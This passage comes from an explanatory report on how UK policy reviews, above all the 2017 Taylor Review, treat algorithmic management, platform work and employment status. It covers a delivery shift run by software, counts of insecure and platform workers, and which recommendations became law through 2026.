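# Good Work and Modern Working Practices: How UK Policy Reviews Treat Algorithmic Management and AI at Work

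## What is algorithmic management, and why does employment status matter to it?

Algorithmic management is the use of automated or semi-automated systems to support or replace the functions of managers, such as allocating shifts or scoring performance. It is most familiar from platform work, which people get through an app or website, such as ride hailing, food delivery and online freelancing. Employment agencies, logistics firms and shops use it as well. In Britain, it raises the older legal question of employment status. The law classes people who work as employees, workers or self-employed, and the category determines whether someone has a right to the minimum wage, to paid holiday or to challenge a dismissal. Software makes people harder to classify because a company can now direct thousands of them closely while its contracts describe each one as an independent business.

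British governments, parliamentary committees, unions and research bodies have reviewed these matters repeatedly since 2016. The best-known review is the Taylor Review of July 2017, an independent report on modern working practices that Theresa May's government commissioned. A government consultation on workplace monitoring closed on 30 September 2026, and another, on employment status, runs until 8 January 2027. The law discussed here is that of Great Britain, since Northern Ireland makes its own employment law.

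### A delivery shift, step by step

Consider a rider who delivers takeaway meals. Platforms differ in the details and change them often, but an evening's work commonly runs as follows.

The rider logs in to the app. Some apps ask for a selfie first and compare it with the photograph on the account. The phone sends its location, and the rider joins the pool of people available in that part of town. A platform may cap the pool when trade is slow. In a restaurant with its own drivers, a shift manager would do all this by setting a rota and seeing who had turned up.

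When an order comes in, software picks a rider, typically by distance from the restaurant and type of vehicle, and sends an offer to the rider's phone. The rider has a short time to accept. The software does the work of a dispatcher, and nobody at the company needs to look at the order.

The offer shows a fee that the software calculates from factors such as distance and demand. The rider can accept or decline the offer but cannot bargain. In an older kind of firm, a manager would have set the rate and had to face workers who thought it too low.

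Once the rider accepts a delivery, the app suggests a route and the phone keeps reporting its location. The platform can compare the rider's progress with its own estimate, and the customer can follow the rider on a map. This lets the platform monitor the rider about as closely as a supervisor cycling behind could.

After the delivery, the customer, and sometimes the restaurant, rates the courier. The software adds the rating to a record that may also include late arrivals and refused offers, so the courier is appraised after every job.

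If the record falls below some threshold, or the location data look like fraud, the platform may send the rider an automatic warning and then close the account, which platforms call deactivation. The equivalent for an employee would be dismissal, normally after a meeting with a manager.

Doctoral researcher Yuliya Vanzhulova Tavares, in *The face of insecurity* from the Work Foundation (a think tank at Lancaster University), defines platform work as piecework in which algorithmic control mediates commissioning, supervision, delivery and payment. Software can also take over one of these tasks and leave the rest to people. *Still in limbo*, also from the Work Foundation, describes Joe, a 27-year-old hospitality agency worker who kept a diary for researchers. He averaged 45 hours a week and spent much of his time, breaks included, watching an app for future shifts. During the diary week, two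 of his shifts fell through and another ended early. He had human supervisors on site, but he depended on an app for the next day's work.

### Advising a manager and deciding without one

A platform's dispatch system acts without anyone's approval, while software elsewhere more often advises managers. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) consultation on workplace monitoring distinguishes between the two. In the typical form of algorithmic management, a system produces a forecast, a risk score or a recommendation, and a human manager decides how to respond. A solely automated decision is one that a system reaches without meaningful human involvement.

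Whether a decision counts as solely automated can depend on whether human involvement is "meaningful". Suppose a warehouse system ranks staff by speed and flags the slowest tenth for a warning. A manager who looks into each case and sometimes overrules the system is treating its output as advice. But if the manager approves the whole list without opening it, the process may count as solely automated, even though a person pressed the button. The consultation document covers this case, saying that oversight does not prevent a decision from being solely automated if it is token or the manager does not exercise it in good faith.

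Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, require safeguards where a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, publishes guidance on what counts as human involvement. The UK government lists promotion, discipline, dismissal, redundancy, performance assessment and the allocation of tasks and shifts among the workplace decisions that could qualify. On the delivery shift, every step could run without a human, but not every step would qualify. A single offer of a short trip is unlikely to be a significant decision, while closing the account of someone who lives off it very probably is. The safeguards apply whatever a person's employment status, so they can cover a rider whom employment law may not protect.

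Much algorithmic management needs no AI. The government's umbrella term is "workplace monitoring technologies", meaning digital tools that employers use to collect, track, analyse or make decisions on information about workers. Ministers prefer it to "surveillance technologies", the phrase in Labour's programme, saying that the tools now do more than observe. Many of the tools rely on simple data collection, fixed rules or analysis by people. A clocking-in system that docks fifteen minutes' pay for arriving at 9.01 uses no machine learning, but the worker still loses the money. Rules that covered only AI would therefore miss a large part of algorithmic management.

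### The three statuses

Section 230 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 defines the first two statuses. An employee works under a contract of employment. The second part of the definition of "worker", limb (b), adds anyone who has another contract to do work personally, unless the other party is a client or customer of that person's own profession or business. Lawyers call these people limb (b) workers, or simply workers. Statute does not define the self-employed, who are in business on their own account. The table gives the main rights of each group, based on the UK government's August 2024 guidance for personnel managers and lawyers, *Employment status and employment rights*.

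| Right | Employee | Worker (limb (b)) | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paid holiday | Yes | Yes | No |
| Workplace pension, above an age and earnings threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection from discrimination | Yes | Yes | In some cases |
| Statutory sick pay | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Maternity leave | Yes | No | No |
| Protection from ordinary unfair dismissal | After 2 years | No | No |
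| Statutory redundancy pay | After 2 years | No | No |

The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, notes that under the Employment Rights Act 2025 protection from unfair dismissal will soon begin six months into a job. Workers also have rights over their time, which matter to anyone who stays logged in to an app all day. *Employment rights*, a guide from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), lists minimum rest breaks and an average working week of no more than 48 hours, a limit workers can opt out of.

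Unlike employment law, tax law recognises only two categories, employed and self-employed. The tax authority and the tax tribunals decide tax status separately, so a finding on employment rights does not necessarily carry over. According to LITRG's *Employment law status*, cycle couriers and Uber drivers are usually self-employed for tax, although courts have found such people to be workers in employment law.

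Employment status depends on how the relationship works in practice, even if the contract calls the person self-employed. The UK government's *Employment status and rights*, a guide for individuals, gives the example of a firm's courier who uses their own van, also works for other firms and earns a fee per delivery. The firm supplies the uniform and sets the route and the order of the drops. The courier can send a replacement only after telling the firm, and only if the replacement has had similar training. The guide concludes that the courier is probably a worker, because the firm has too much control for the courier to be running a business, while the van, the fee per delivery and the other clients point away from employee status.

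The same guide lists signs of worker status, and several closely match the delivery shift: a recommended route, customer ratings with a penalty for poor ones, and pay set by the company. So the software a platform uses in place of supervisors also leaves evidence of supervision. Platforms can reply that riders log in when they like, refuse jobs and work for competitors. They can also point to a substitution clause, a contract term that lets the rider send someone else. The clause matters because worker status at present requires personal service, meaning that the person must do the work themselves. Courts weighing control against substitution have reached different outcomes for drivers and riders.

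*Employment Status* (Raikes, 2024), a report for the left-leaning Fabian Society, explains why employment status matters in terms of a bargain. Employees let somebody else control how they work in return for pay and legal protection. A company that engages self-employed people saves on costs and liabilities but still wants consistent service, so it seeks control over them, and technology now makes that control possible at scale. When a company has that control but the people it engages lack the protection, the result is bogus self-employment, in which a business treats someone as self-employed who is in fact a worker or an employee.

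Many people like working this way, though. In the YouGov survey that Raikes commissioned, 85 per cent of self-employed people were satisfied with their independence, against 72 per cent of everyone in work. Only 34 per cent were satisfied with their workplace rights, against 61 per cent of everyone in work. A fifth of everyone in work said they would prefer a middle ground with some core rights and some flexibility. Zero-hours and agency employees were less satisfied than the workforce as a whole with both their independence (60 per cent) and their rights (35 per cent), which suggests that full legal status alone does not provide much security.

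Worker status also gives delivery riders little help when they are deactivated. If a tribunal declares a rider to be a worker, the rider can claim the minimum wage and holiday pay, but cannot bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim over a deactivation. According to *Employment status*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, this would remain true under the proposals now out for consultation.

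### How many people this concerns

Zero-hours contracts, under which the employer guarantees no hours, are the easiest part to count. Using the Office for National Statistics (ONS) Labour Force Survey, the Work Foundation reports that a record 1.25 million people were on one in their main job in July to September 2026. That is 104,000 more than two years earlier and a little under 4 per cent of people in work. Nearly three in ten people on these contracts want more hours and are available to work them. Worry about changing hours extends well beyond this group. McCurdy, in *Zero to hero?*, a comment piece for the Resolution Foundation think tank, estimates that 2.4 million workers feel "very anxious" about unexpected changes to their hours. Many people with some guaranteed hours still have their shifts changed.

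Estimates of "insecure work" depend on the definition used. The Work Foundation counts 6.8 million people, or one worker in five, as being in severely insecure work, which it defines as a mix of financial and contractual insecurity with limited rights. Its *Marked increase in the use of zero-hour contracts* places 73.5 per cent of people on zero-hours contracts in that group. The government's survey of precarious work covered people on zero-hours, agency and temporary contracts and the low-income self-employed, according to Ellis (2026) in *Government issues Technical report on Precarious Work and Economically Inactive Survey*, a summary from the law firm Thompsons. Neither definition identifies people managed by software. Both can include a cleaner on a temporary contract with a human boss and leave out a well-paid engineer whose employer logs every keystroke.

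Estimates of the number of platform workers vary widely. The low estimate comes from the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers. Its report *The gig economy* (2023) used Labour Force Survey answers about earning money through websites or apps in the past three months. From that work Raikes takes a figure of around 500,000 people, excluding those who rent out property or sell goods, and gives this as 1.4 per cent of the 30 million in employment, although it is nearer 1.7 per cent. Vanzhulova Tavares, using the nationally representative household survey Understanding Society, estimates 13.2 per cent of the economically active population in 2023, which would be some 4.5 million people.

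The TUC backed two earlier surveys, which asked about different periods. *UK's gig economy workforce has doubled since 2016* (2019), from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), reported that 9.6 per cent of working-age adults did platform work at least once a week, up from 4.7 per cent in 2016. In a July 2021 survey of 2,201 workers, 22.6 per cent had worked for a platform at some point, according to Personnel Today's *Number of gig economy workers triples over past five years*.

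The estimates differ partly because some count anyone who has done platform work "at some point" and others only those who did it "in the past three months". Whether they include online work also matters, since Vanzhulova Tavares finds four people working online, such as freelancing through Upwork, for every one doing local jobs like driving or cleaning. But definitions do not explain the whole gap. That ratio puts about 900,000 of the 4.5 million in local platform work, whereas the CIPD data, in which over half of gig workers are desk-based, imply fewer than 250,000. Findings on how much people depend on the work also differ. The 2019 survey found that most used it to top up other income, while Vanzhulova Tavares finds that it is the main job for 62 per cent.

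There is no official count of gig economy workers because there is no agreed definition of one. The ONS gave this explanation in a 2021 reply to an information request, quoted in the CIPD's *UK gig economy*. An ONS spokesperson repeated it in late 2025 to the Big Issue, which published *Insecure work and the gig economy*. It is safest to say that the drivers and riders whose cases have shaped the law number in the hundreds of thousands. Estimates in the millions are made up mostly of people who work at desks.

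### Who conducts reviews, and what force they have

None of the bodies that review this field can change the law by reporting on it. An independent reviewer, such as Matthew Taylor in 2017, works at the government's invitation, and ministers can accept the advice or set it aside. A government consultation can lead to legislation more directly, because the department running it can also draft the law. Even so, every page of the 2026 monitoring consultation is labelled "not government policy", and the only firm promise in it is that a response will follow. Select committees are official committees of MPs or peers. They can call for witnesses and papers, and by convention the government answers their reports, usually within two months. All-party parliamentary groups sound similar but are informal associations with no official standing, and ministers need not reply to them.

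Unions and research institutes can only try to persuade, and it helps to know who funded their work. Evri, the parcel company, sponsored the Fabian report on employment status, and a group of trade unionists advised on it. Their arguments can still reach government. One of those advisers, Kate Dearden, then at the Community union, is now the employment rights minister, and both 2026 consultations went out in her name.

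Political promises also have uncertain force. In 2024 Labour told voters that it would move towards a single worker status, merging the categories of employee and worker, and would begin consulting in its first year of office. In a parliamentary debate on 15 April 2026, a speaker complained that the second year was nearly over with no sign of a consultation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026) consultation on employment status opened on 14 October. It proposes "targeted reforms" and leaves the merger for later.

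## What did the Taylor Review recommend, and what did it say about technology?

Theresa May commissioned the Taylor Review on 1 October 2016, less than three months after she became prime minister. She had promised to do more for people who work around the clock without job security, according to Osborne Clarke's *Employment practices under review* (2016). Another law firm, Dechert, pointed to a more immediate cause in *Good Work, The Taylor Review of Modern Working Practices* (2017), which was that people working for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo had gone to court over their employment status, and some had won.

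The UK Government's *Employment Practices in the Modern Economy* describes the task as working out how employment practices need to change to keep pace with modern business models. Bales, Bogg and Novitz, three labour lawyers at the University of Bristol, noted that Theresa May's government wished to support a "diverse ecology" of these models while accepting that some regulation might follow.

Matthew Taylor, the chair, ran the RSA (Royal Society of Arts), a charity that works on social policy, and had once advised Tony Blair. Of the panel's other three members, Greg Marsh dealt with entrepreneurs and business, Diane Nicol with the legal profession, and Paul Broadbent, who headed the regulator of gangmasters, with the enforcement agencies. No trade unionist sat on the panel, and the Institute of Employment Rights complained about this in *Govt investigation into gig economy involves no workers'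 representatives* (2016), the day after ministers named the members.

The panel published its report on 11 July 2017. The Law Society, in *Good Work Plan and the Taylor Review*, counts 53 recommendations. The panel scattered its proposals through 115 pages and didn't list them, hoping that people would read the whole report. Within three months, Taylor admitted in the RSA's *Good work in progress* (2017) that this was a mistake. Commentators had picked out the newsworthy proposals and largely ignored the rest.

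### What counts as good work

Taylor, Marsh and colleagues (2017), in *Good Work*, set one overriding aim: all work in the UK should be fair and decent, with realistic scope for development and fulfilment. To give "good" some content they borrowed a model of job quality from QuInnE, a European research project. It has six headings:

- wages, including how much pay varies
- employment quality, such as job security and predictable hours
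- education and training
- working conditions, which include discretion over tasks and the intensity of the work
- work-life balance, including personal control over hours
- consultative participation and collective representation, meaning a say in decisions, directly or through a union or works council

An app that sets the pace of a shift affects at least four of these. The panel, though, mainly used the list to argue that people want different things and will trade one for another. It surveyed 1,149 people who worked through platforms and similar companies, and 75 per cent said they were satisfied with their ability to set their own hours. The panel called the survey informal, and it would have missed anyone who had already left platform work. The panel also wanted the government to report on job quality every year, with the business secretary answerable for it.

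Their seven-point plan runs as follows, in shortened form:

1. Make good work for all the explicit goal of national strategy, with baseline protection for everyone and more consistent taxation of labour.
2. Protect the two-way flexibility of platform work while ensuring fairness, and draw a clearer line between workers and the self-employed.
3. Help firms to make the right choices and people to use their rights, with extra protection for dependent contractors.
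4. Rely on good management and strong employment relations within firms, ahead of national regulation.
5. Give everyone realistic ways to improve their prospects at work.
6. Take a more active approach to health at work.
7. Back up the National Living Wage with plans for each sector, so that people do not get stuck on it.

The fourth point reflected the panel's general view that Britain's flexible labour market was a success that needed adjusting, an approach it called "the British way". But the panel wanted new law on employment status.

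### Dependent contractors

The panel complained that Parliament had written too little of the law on employment status. Statute defines employees and workers in a few lines, so judges had developed their own tests: whether the person must do the work personally, how much control the business has, whether each side has a continuing obligation to offer and accept work (mutuality of obligation), and whether the person is running a business. Courts weigh these tests differently from case to case, and a company with lawyers can handle that uncertainty much more easily than a courier can.

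Tax made the distinction between employees and the self-employed financially important. The panel calculated that, on an average salary of about £28,000, the state collected £7,330 a year in tax and national insurance if the person was an employee and £5,240 if they were self-employed. Businesses paid no employer's national insurance on self-employed people's work, so a firm that relied on them could undercut a rival that hired staff, even before counting the savings on holiday pay.

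Taylor and colleagues proposed keeping the three employment statuses. They rejected the two-way split used in tax law because the middle category gives basic protection to people in casual arrangements. They also rejected a scheme in which every worker would build up an employee's rights over time. Labour, by contrast, later aimed for a single worker status. In the statute, "worker" covers employees as well as the middle group, limb (b) workers, so the panel suggested renaming the middle group "dependent contractors".

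Parliament would then write the main tests for each status into an Act and leave the detail to regulations and guidance, which ministers can update faster. For dependent contractors, control would count for more and personal service for less. The panel noted that a business could control almost everything about someone's work, from pay rates to discipline, and still avoid giving them worker status if the contract contained a genuine right of substitution. It did not want the lack of personal service to rule out that status automatically. Employees would still have to do their work in person, a distinction that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK gig economy Taylor Review released* (2017) also drew.

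The delivery rider from the previous section might have a contract that lets the rider send a friend instead. Under the law as the panel described it, that clause could defeat the rider's claim if the right was real. Under the panel's proposal, a tribunal would look first at the fee the platform sets, how it directs the work and the sanctions it can apply, and would treat the substitution clause as one factor among several. The panel expected this change to protect only a very small number of extra people, relative to the whole workforce.

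Taylor gave more detail on the scheme in a 2018 post for the RSA. He compared it to the test for UK tax residence, which starts with one main question, the number of days spent in the country, and turns to secondary ones only if needed. For employment status, the main question would be whether the person works under supervision, direction and control. Substitution would matter only if that question did not settle the case, and he would drop mutuality of obligation or consider it last. The government's 2026 consultation on employment status also proposes a control test.

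The panel also wanted to shift the burden of proof on employment status. A claimant normally had to show that they were a worker before a tribunal would consider whether they had missed out on holiday pay. The panel would have made the business prove that the claimant was not a worker, but only if the claimant first obtained a favourable result from a new online status tool and a certificate from Acas, the state conciliation service. These conditions were meant to discourage vexatious claims, but they would also have made the reform depend on a tool that did not exist and that the panel said nobody could start building until Parliament had rewritten the law.

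At the time, claimants could pay up to £1,200 in tribunal fees before learning that their employment status did not entitle them to bring the claim. The Taylor Review therefore recommended a quick preliminary ruling on status, without a fee. Soon afterwards, the Supreme Court declared tribunal fees unlawful, which removed the need for a fee exemption.

### Paying by the task

If platform riders became dependent contractors, they would have a right to the minimum wage, and someone would have to decide which minutes count towards it. The panel thought it unreasonable for people to expect an hourly wage for logging in when they know there is no work. It had also heard of so many people signing on at once that earnings fell below the legal minimum.

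The Taylor Review proposed adapting an existing piece-rate rule that lets employers pay by output, for example to people who fill envelopes at home. A platform could pay per task if its own data showed that "an average individual, working averagely hard" would clear the minimum wage with a 20 per cent margin of error. It would also have to tell people their likely earnings, ideally in real time. This would apply only to people who are completely free to choose when they work and which jobs they accept. A care worker travelling between fixed appointments would stay under the ordinary rules.

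The National Living Wage, the minimum for people aged 21 and over, has been £12.71 an hour since April 2026. Adding 20 per cent gives £15.25. If the average rider completes three deliveries an hour, the platform would have to pay at least a third of £15.25 for each, or £5.09 after rounding up. In 2017, when the wage was £7.50, the same calculation gave £3.

| Deliveries in the hour | Rider earns at £5.09 each | Compared with £12.71 |
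|---|---|---|
| 4 | £20.36 | £7.65 above |
| 3 | £15.27 | £2.56 above |
| 2 | £10.18 | £2.53 below |
| 1 | £5.09 | £7.62 below |

A rider has to make two and a half deliveries an hour to earn the minimum wage, so the margin protects riders who are up to about a sixth slower than average. Those who are slower, or who get too few orders in a quiet hour, earn less.

The required fee also depends heavily on how the platform measures the hour. If each delivery takes 15 minutes from acceptance to doorstep and the platform counts only those minutes, the average rider completes four deliveries in a counted hour, and the required fee falls to £3.82. The same rider would earn £11.46 for the three deliveries completed in an hour logged in. The panel left the measure open, but it noted recent case law that distinguished merely having the app open from being available and looking for work, and it asked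 ministers to think hard about how to prevent abuse.

The Taylor Review was also vague about pay in quiet periods. The Week's preview, *Taylor Review criticised for going too far*, assumed that anyone who accepted work after a warning of low pay would fall outside the minimum wage. The published report says only that someone who knowingly works at a time of low demand "should take some responsibility for this decision", and does not specify whether the minimum wage would still apply.

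Critics focused on that sentence. A HuffPost UK writer noted that the GMB union had already persuaded a tribunal that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, and warned that the plan could push people below it. IBTimes UK's *Taylor Review fudge will do nothing to prevent the gig economy's race* also accused Taylor of taking away a guaranteed wage. Tax Journal (2017) published doubts that the scheme would be easy to legislate for or enforce. The Oxford Internet Institute, a research department of Oxford University, called the idea forward-looking but predicted an argument over it, since platforms would already hold all the data they needed to work out an hourly rate. Platforms might then be asked why they don't pay the average they can calculate.

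That objection is hard to answer on the panel's own terms. A fee per delivery leaves much of the cost of idle time with the rider, whereas an hourly wage for riders who are available for work would put it on the platform, which decides how many riders to admit. In exchange, the panel offered riders the freedom to choose when to log in and which jobs to accept, which a platform that pays by the hour has every reason to restrict.

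Taylor kept defending the principle. When two Commons committees published a draft bill based on his report, he told Personnel Today that he was "delighted" but that the MPs had not dealt with piecework or true on-demand work. By 2018 he conceded in a post for the RSA that the scheme had "proved pretty friendless", and the government's consultation on employment status did not mention it.

### One-sided flexibility

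The panel used the term "one-sided flexibility" for arrangements in which the employer can vary the hours and the worker carries the risk. People told the panel that they had to be available at short notice with no promise of work, and could not plan a holiday or get a mortgage. Some were afraid to complain in case they stopped getting shifts.

The Taylor Review opposed a ban on zero-hours contracts, citing a trial in which McDonald's offered staff fixed hours and about 80 per cent chose to stay flexible. Instead, it proposed that the Low Pay Commission, which advises ministers on the minimum wage, study a higher minimum for hours that a contract does not guarantee. Somebody with six guaranteed hours who worked twenty would get the ordinary minimum for six and the higher rate for fourteen. The Review left the size of the premium to the Commission. The rule would cost nothing to employers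 that already paid well above the minimum, so it targeted low-paid work.

The Taylor Review recommended that, after 12 months, people on zero-hours contracts should have the right to request a contract reflecting the hours they usually worked, and agency workers the right to request a direct job with the hiring firm. The firm would have to consider an agency worker's request in a reasonable manner but could still refuse. Large companies would have to publish how many requests they received and how many they granted, which might have embarrassed those with the worst records.

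The review also proposed giving employees and dependent contractors a written statement of their terms and rights on their first day, with a right to claim compensation if they didn't receive it. At the time, only employees had a right to a statement, and only after two months. Agencies would have to be clearer about pay and who pays it. The panel had heard of umbrella companies, which run payroll for agencies, taking fees of £15 to £35 a week. It also wanted to abolish the "Swedish derogation", a type of contract that let agencies avoid giving agency workers the same pay as the hirer's own staff. Every worker would get sick pay regardless of income, and the entitlement would build up with length of service.

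The Taylor Review proposed two technical changes that would have mattered to people with irregular work. Many employee rights depend on continuous service, which a gap of more than a week could break, so the Review recommended extending the allowed gap to a month. It also wanted employers to average holiday pay over 52 weeks instead of 12, so that a quiet spell before a holiday would not reduce that pay.

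The panel recommended that the tax authority, which already enforced the minimum wage, also enforce holiday pay for the lowest paid. It recommended that the state collect unpaid tribunal awards, citing 2013 research that found 34 per cent of awards in England and Wales, and 46 per cent in Scotland, stayed unpaid even after claimants took enforcement action. It also recommended that tribunals consider penalties and costs against a business that lost an employment status case and then fought another claimant on much the same facts. The panel noted that the 2016 ruling against Uber applied only to the two drivers who had brought the case.

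On worker representation, the panel proposed changes to the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations, under which staff can require an employer to set up formal consultation. The Regulations applied to organisations with at least 50 employees, and 10 per cent of employees had to back the request, with a minimum of 15 people. The panel wanted to cut the share to 2 per cent and count workers as well as employees. It did not mention the minimum of 15. If that minimum stayed, the lower share would have its full effect only in workforces of 750 or more, because 2 per cent of a smaller workforce is fewer than 15 people.

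### Technology as opportunity

Taylor and colleagues discussed technology in almost every part of the report, usually with approval. They wrote that platforms offer "genuine two way flexibility" to people who may not be able to work in more conventional ways. Platforms could also use their data to tell people what they were likely to earn before they signed on, and to support the piece-rate scheme. Software could help in supermarkets too. Tesco had told the panel about an app that would let staff choose overtime across departments and stores.

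The Taylor Review discusses ratings in its chapter on skills. The panel thought a good rating was useful evidence of experience, and urged the government to "strongly encourage" platforms to let people take their verified ratings with them and show them to others. A driver with five years of good reviews, for example, would not have to start from nothing on a rival app.

The panel put most of its hopes in what it called WorkerTech, technology that helps working people share information, organise or pool risks. Its examples included New York's Black Car Fund, which adds 2.5 per cent to passengers' fares and compensates drivers injured at work, and Coworker.org, an American petition site credited with prompting a change in parental leave at Netflix. The panel wanted the government to fund a "Catalyst" to help such ventures start in Britain, and to support technology through which self-employed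 people could discuss common problems. That would have been a modest substitute for collective bargaining. The panel acknowledged that trade union legislation did not cover the self-employed, and did not propose extending it to them.

The Taylor Review also discussed how technology could help the state. It proposed an online tool to indicate a person's employment status, and accredited cashless payment platforms to reduce tax evasion. It described an Estonian pilot in which Uber passed drivers' earnings to the tax authority, which could then fill in the drivers' tax forms.

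The Taylor Review was brief and cautious about automation. The panel thought predictions of job losses varied too widely to act on, and considered the subject "largely an area for a watching brief". The last chapter was more positive about AI, and came close to a principle for designing software at work, that it is easier and more efficient to adapt systems to people than the reverse. Its example was a modern cockpit, where AI prevents overload by selecting the information a pilot needs at that moment. But the recommendation that followed was that industrial strategy should take account of "human factors" in driving productivity, and it gave workers no rights.

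### What the panel left out

The panel came closest to addressing algorithmic management in its discussion of employment status. It wanted legislation to spell out what control means now, looking beyond whether somebody supervises the daily work. Such a definition could cover an app that sets fees, ranks riders and closes accounts. The app's control would then help to prove that a rider was a dependent contractor. The rider would gain a worker's rights, but the definition would not require any change to the software.

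Nothing in the report would have required a company to explain an automated decision. Platforms were to publish real-time information about demand and earnings, but riders would still not have known why an app offered a job to someone else or why their own offers had dwindled. The new written statement would cover pay, hours and statutory rights, but not how a system allocated work or scored performance. The section on portable ratings does not cover wrong or malicious ratings, or any right to challenge them. Nor did the panel propose a remedy for workers whose platform deactivated them, although it had heard that workers without unfair dismissal rights were afraid to speak up.

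The Taylor Review did not discuss monitoring either, although it had some relevant evidence. The share of people in routine and semi-routine jobs who said they had no freedom to decide how to organise their work had risen from 42 per cent in 2005 to 57 per cent in 2015. The panel attributed this to bad management and did not consider whether handheld scanners, scheduling software or targets set by computer had contributed. They may not have, but it was an obvious possibility to check.

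Whether the Review omitted consultation on new software is more debatable. The information and consultation rules already covered decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how an employer organises work, and introducing a new system for setting shifts could well count. The Review's proposals to cut the threshold and count workers might therefore have given more people a say over software. The panel never made that connection, and its examples concerned restructuring and redundancies.

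This was partly because the panel had ten months to cover a very broad subject, and it warned that it was bound to have covered some aspects of good work inadequately. It was also asking about technology in 2017, when the argument was about whether Uber drivers were self-employed. In December 2018, *Good news on good work* (Taylor, 2018) described the impact of technology as a "crucial issue" on which the RSA's Future of Work Centre was now concentrating.

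### Unions, lawyers and business respond

Business was the most positive of the three. Nolan's *Good Work* (2018), which introduces a journal symposium on the report, observed that the report had divided public opinion but that companies broadly welcomed its praise for flexible labour markets and its voluntary approach. The CIPD liked the emphasis on good management but was wary of more regulation and of the premium for non-guaranteed hours, according to an academic round-up, *Introduction to review articles on ‘Good work’*. The Week reported complaints, including from gig companies, that the middle status was too vaguely defined. Lewis Silkin's *The future of employment law* (2017) warned clients that the recommendations would have profound implications for all employers, including those outside the gig economy.

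Unions, notably the TUC, thought the report was too weak. The London Freelance Branch of the journalists' union noted in *Taylor Review of precarious work disappoints* that Taylor had not called for abolishing zero-hours contracts. The evidence unions sent to the panel shows how far their views were from the panel's.

| What unions asked for | What the panel recommended |
|---|---|
| GMB: a right to a fixed-hours contract after a set period | A right to request one after 12 months |
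| GMB: full employment rights from the first day | Qualifying periods stay, but a gap of up to a month no longer breaks service |
| Unison: a premium for hours beyond the contract | A study of a premium, limited to the minimum wage |
| Unison: compensation for shifts cancelled at short notice | Nothing; the panel thought penalties too complex to enforce |
| GMB: a written statement for all workers from the first day | Accepted |

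The unions got some of what they wanted on information and much less on guaranteed hours. In an October 2017 post for the RSA, Taylor replied that a "friendly insider" had told him the day before the launch that the unions had already agreed their line, and that they were more nuanced in private. He also defended his "more nudge than shove" method of setting a large goal and moving towards it in steps that a government might actually take. He urged opposition parties to vote for those steps even while promising to go further in office.

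Many people in employment law had a different objection. They thought the existing framework worked and could adapt to new kinds of business, but needed to be enforced. Taylor said his own panel had split over this. Some members thought a new definition of worker status would be extremely difficult to write without creating worse problems. He admitted that the end of tribunal fees and a run of court victories for claimants had strengthened their case, and he called the argument "finely balanced".

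He still favoured legislation, for two reasons. Delivery firms that treated their drivers as workers or employees were struggling to compete with firms that used substitution clauses as legal cover, and he wanted Parliament to close that route. And if tax and employment law classified people in the same way, a finding by the tax authority could carry over to employment rights. The first reason bears more directly on platforms, because better enforcement does little when a company has found a clause that keeps it within the law.

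Taylor also thought he had explained the idea of a "dependent contractor" badly, and many readers took it for a new legal status. A HuffPost UK article, for example, placed it somewhere between self-employment and employment and got the name wrong. Taylor wrote for the RSA that it was meant as a category within worker status, with a special arrangement so that firms paying the living wage could keep offering work on demand. The confusion is understandable, because the panel had proposed a new name, a new test and a different way of calculating pay all at once.

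In a 2018 RSA post on employment status, Taylor also proposed that councils of employers in each sector publish guidance on where the line between statuses should fall in their trade, which the courts might take into account. This might have satisfied some of those who doubted the value of new legislation. Shop owners, for example, would know that an agency offering "self-employed" sales assistants was probably breaking the law. Taylor had recently heard from a firm doing this, which seemed surprised when he told it that its model could not be legal.

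Taylor welcomed the specific commitments on rights and enforcement in the government's formal 2018 response to the report. In the RSA's *Matthew Taylor comment on government response to his review*, he said the government still needed encouragement to be bold on employment status, pay for people with variable hours and worker representation.

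## Which of the Taylor Review's recommendations became law?

Governments have acted on many of the Taylor Review's smaller proposals but few of its larger ones. Ministers changed the rules on written statements, agency pay, holiday pay and staff consultation in April 2020, and decided in July 2022 not to change the law on employment status. Parliament has legislated twice on unpredictable hours, but the government never brought the 2023 law into force, and the new rights in the Employment Rights Act 2025 have no start date.

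Theresa May's government replied to the review on 7 February 2018 and began consultations on employment status, transparency, agency work and enforcement. Its Good Work Plan of 17 December 2018 set out which proposals it intended to turn into law. The table traces the main recommendations up to December 2026.

| Recommendation | Government response | Legal change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer employment status tests in an Act | Promised in 2018, dropped in 2022 | None; new guidance only | July 2022 |
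| Written statement for workers on the first day | Accepted | Right now covers workers as well as employees, from day one | April 2020 |
| End the Swedish derogation on agency pay | Accepted | Abolished | April 2020 |
| Average holiday pay over 52 weeks | Accepted | Reference period rose from 12 weeks to 52 | April 2020 |
| Let 2 per cent of staff trigger formal consultation | Accepted the percentage, kept the minimum of 15 people | Threshold fell from 10 per cent to 2 | April 2020 |
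| Tougher penalties for repeat offenders | Accepted | Maximum penalty for aggravated breaches rose from £5,000 to £20,000 | April 2019 |
| Higher minimum wage for non-guaranteed hours | Asked the Low Pay Commission, which advised against it | None | December 2018 |
| Right to request guaranteed hours after 12 months | Accepted | 2023 Act, never in force; the 2025 Act instead makes employers offer guaranteed hours | Start date to be confirmed |
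| Piece rates for platform work | Consulted | None; guidance on working time | July 2022 |
| Sick pay regardless of income | Consulted in 2019, shelved in 2021, revived by Labour | 2025 Act removed the earnings limit | April 2026 |
| Longer gaps allowed in continuous service | Promised in 2018 | None | No date |
| State enforcement of holiday pay | Accepted | 2025 Act gives the task to the Fair Work Agency | Not yet in force |

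### The changes of April 2020

The April 2020 reforms mainly help people whose employment status is undisputed. Couriers whose company accepts that they are workers now receive a statement of pay, hours and other terms on their first day, but those whose company calls them self-employed still have to establish that they are workers before they can use this right.

Agencies can no longer use the Swedish derogation, under which agency workers gave up equal pay with the hirer's own staff in exchange for a permanent contract and some pay between assignments. All agency workers now gain the right to equal pay after 12 weeks in the same job.

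The change to staff consultation was smaller than it looked because ministers kept the minimum of 15 people and continued to count only employees. In a warehouse with 200 employees, the number who must sign a request fell only from 20 to 15.

### Why ministers left employment status alone

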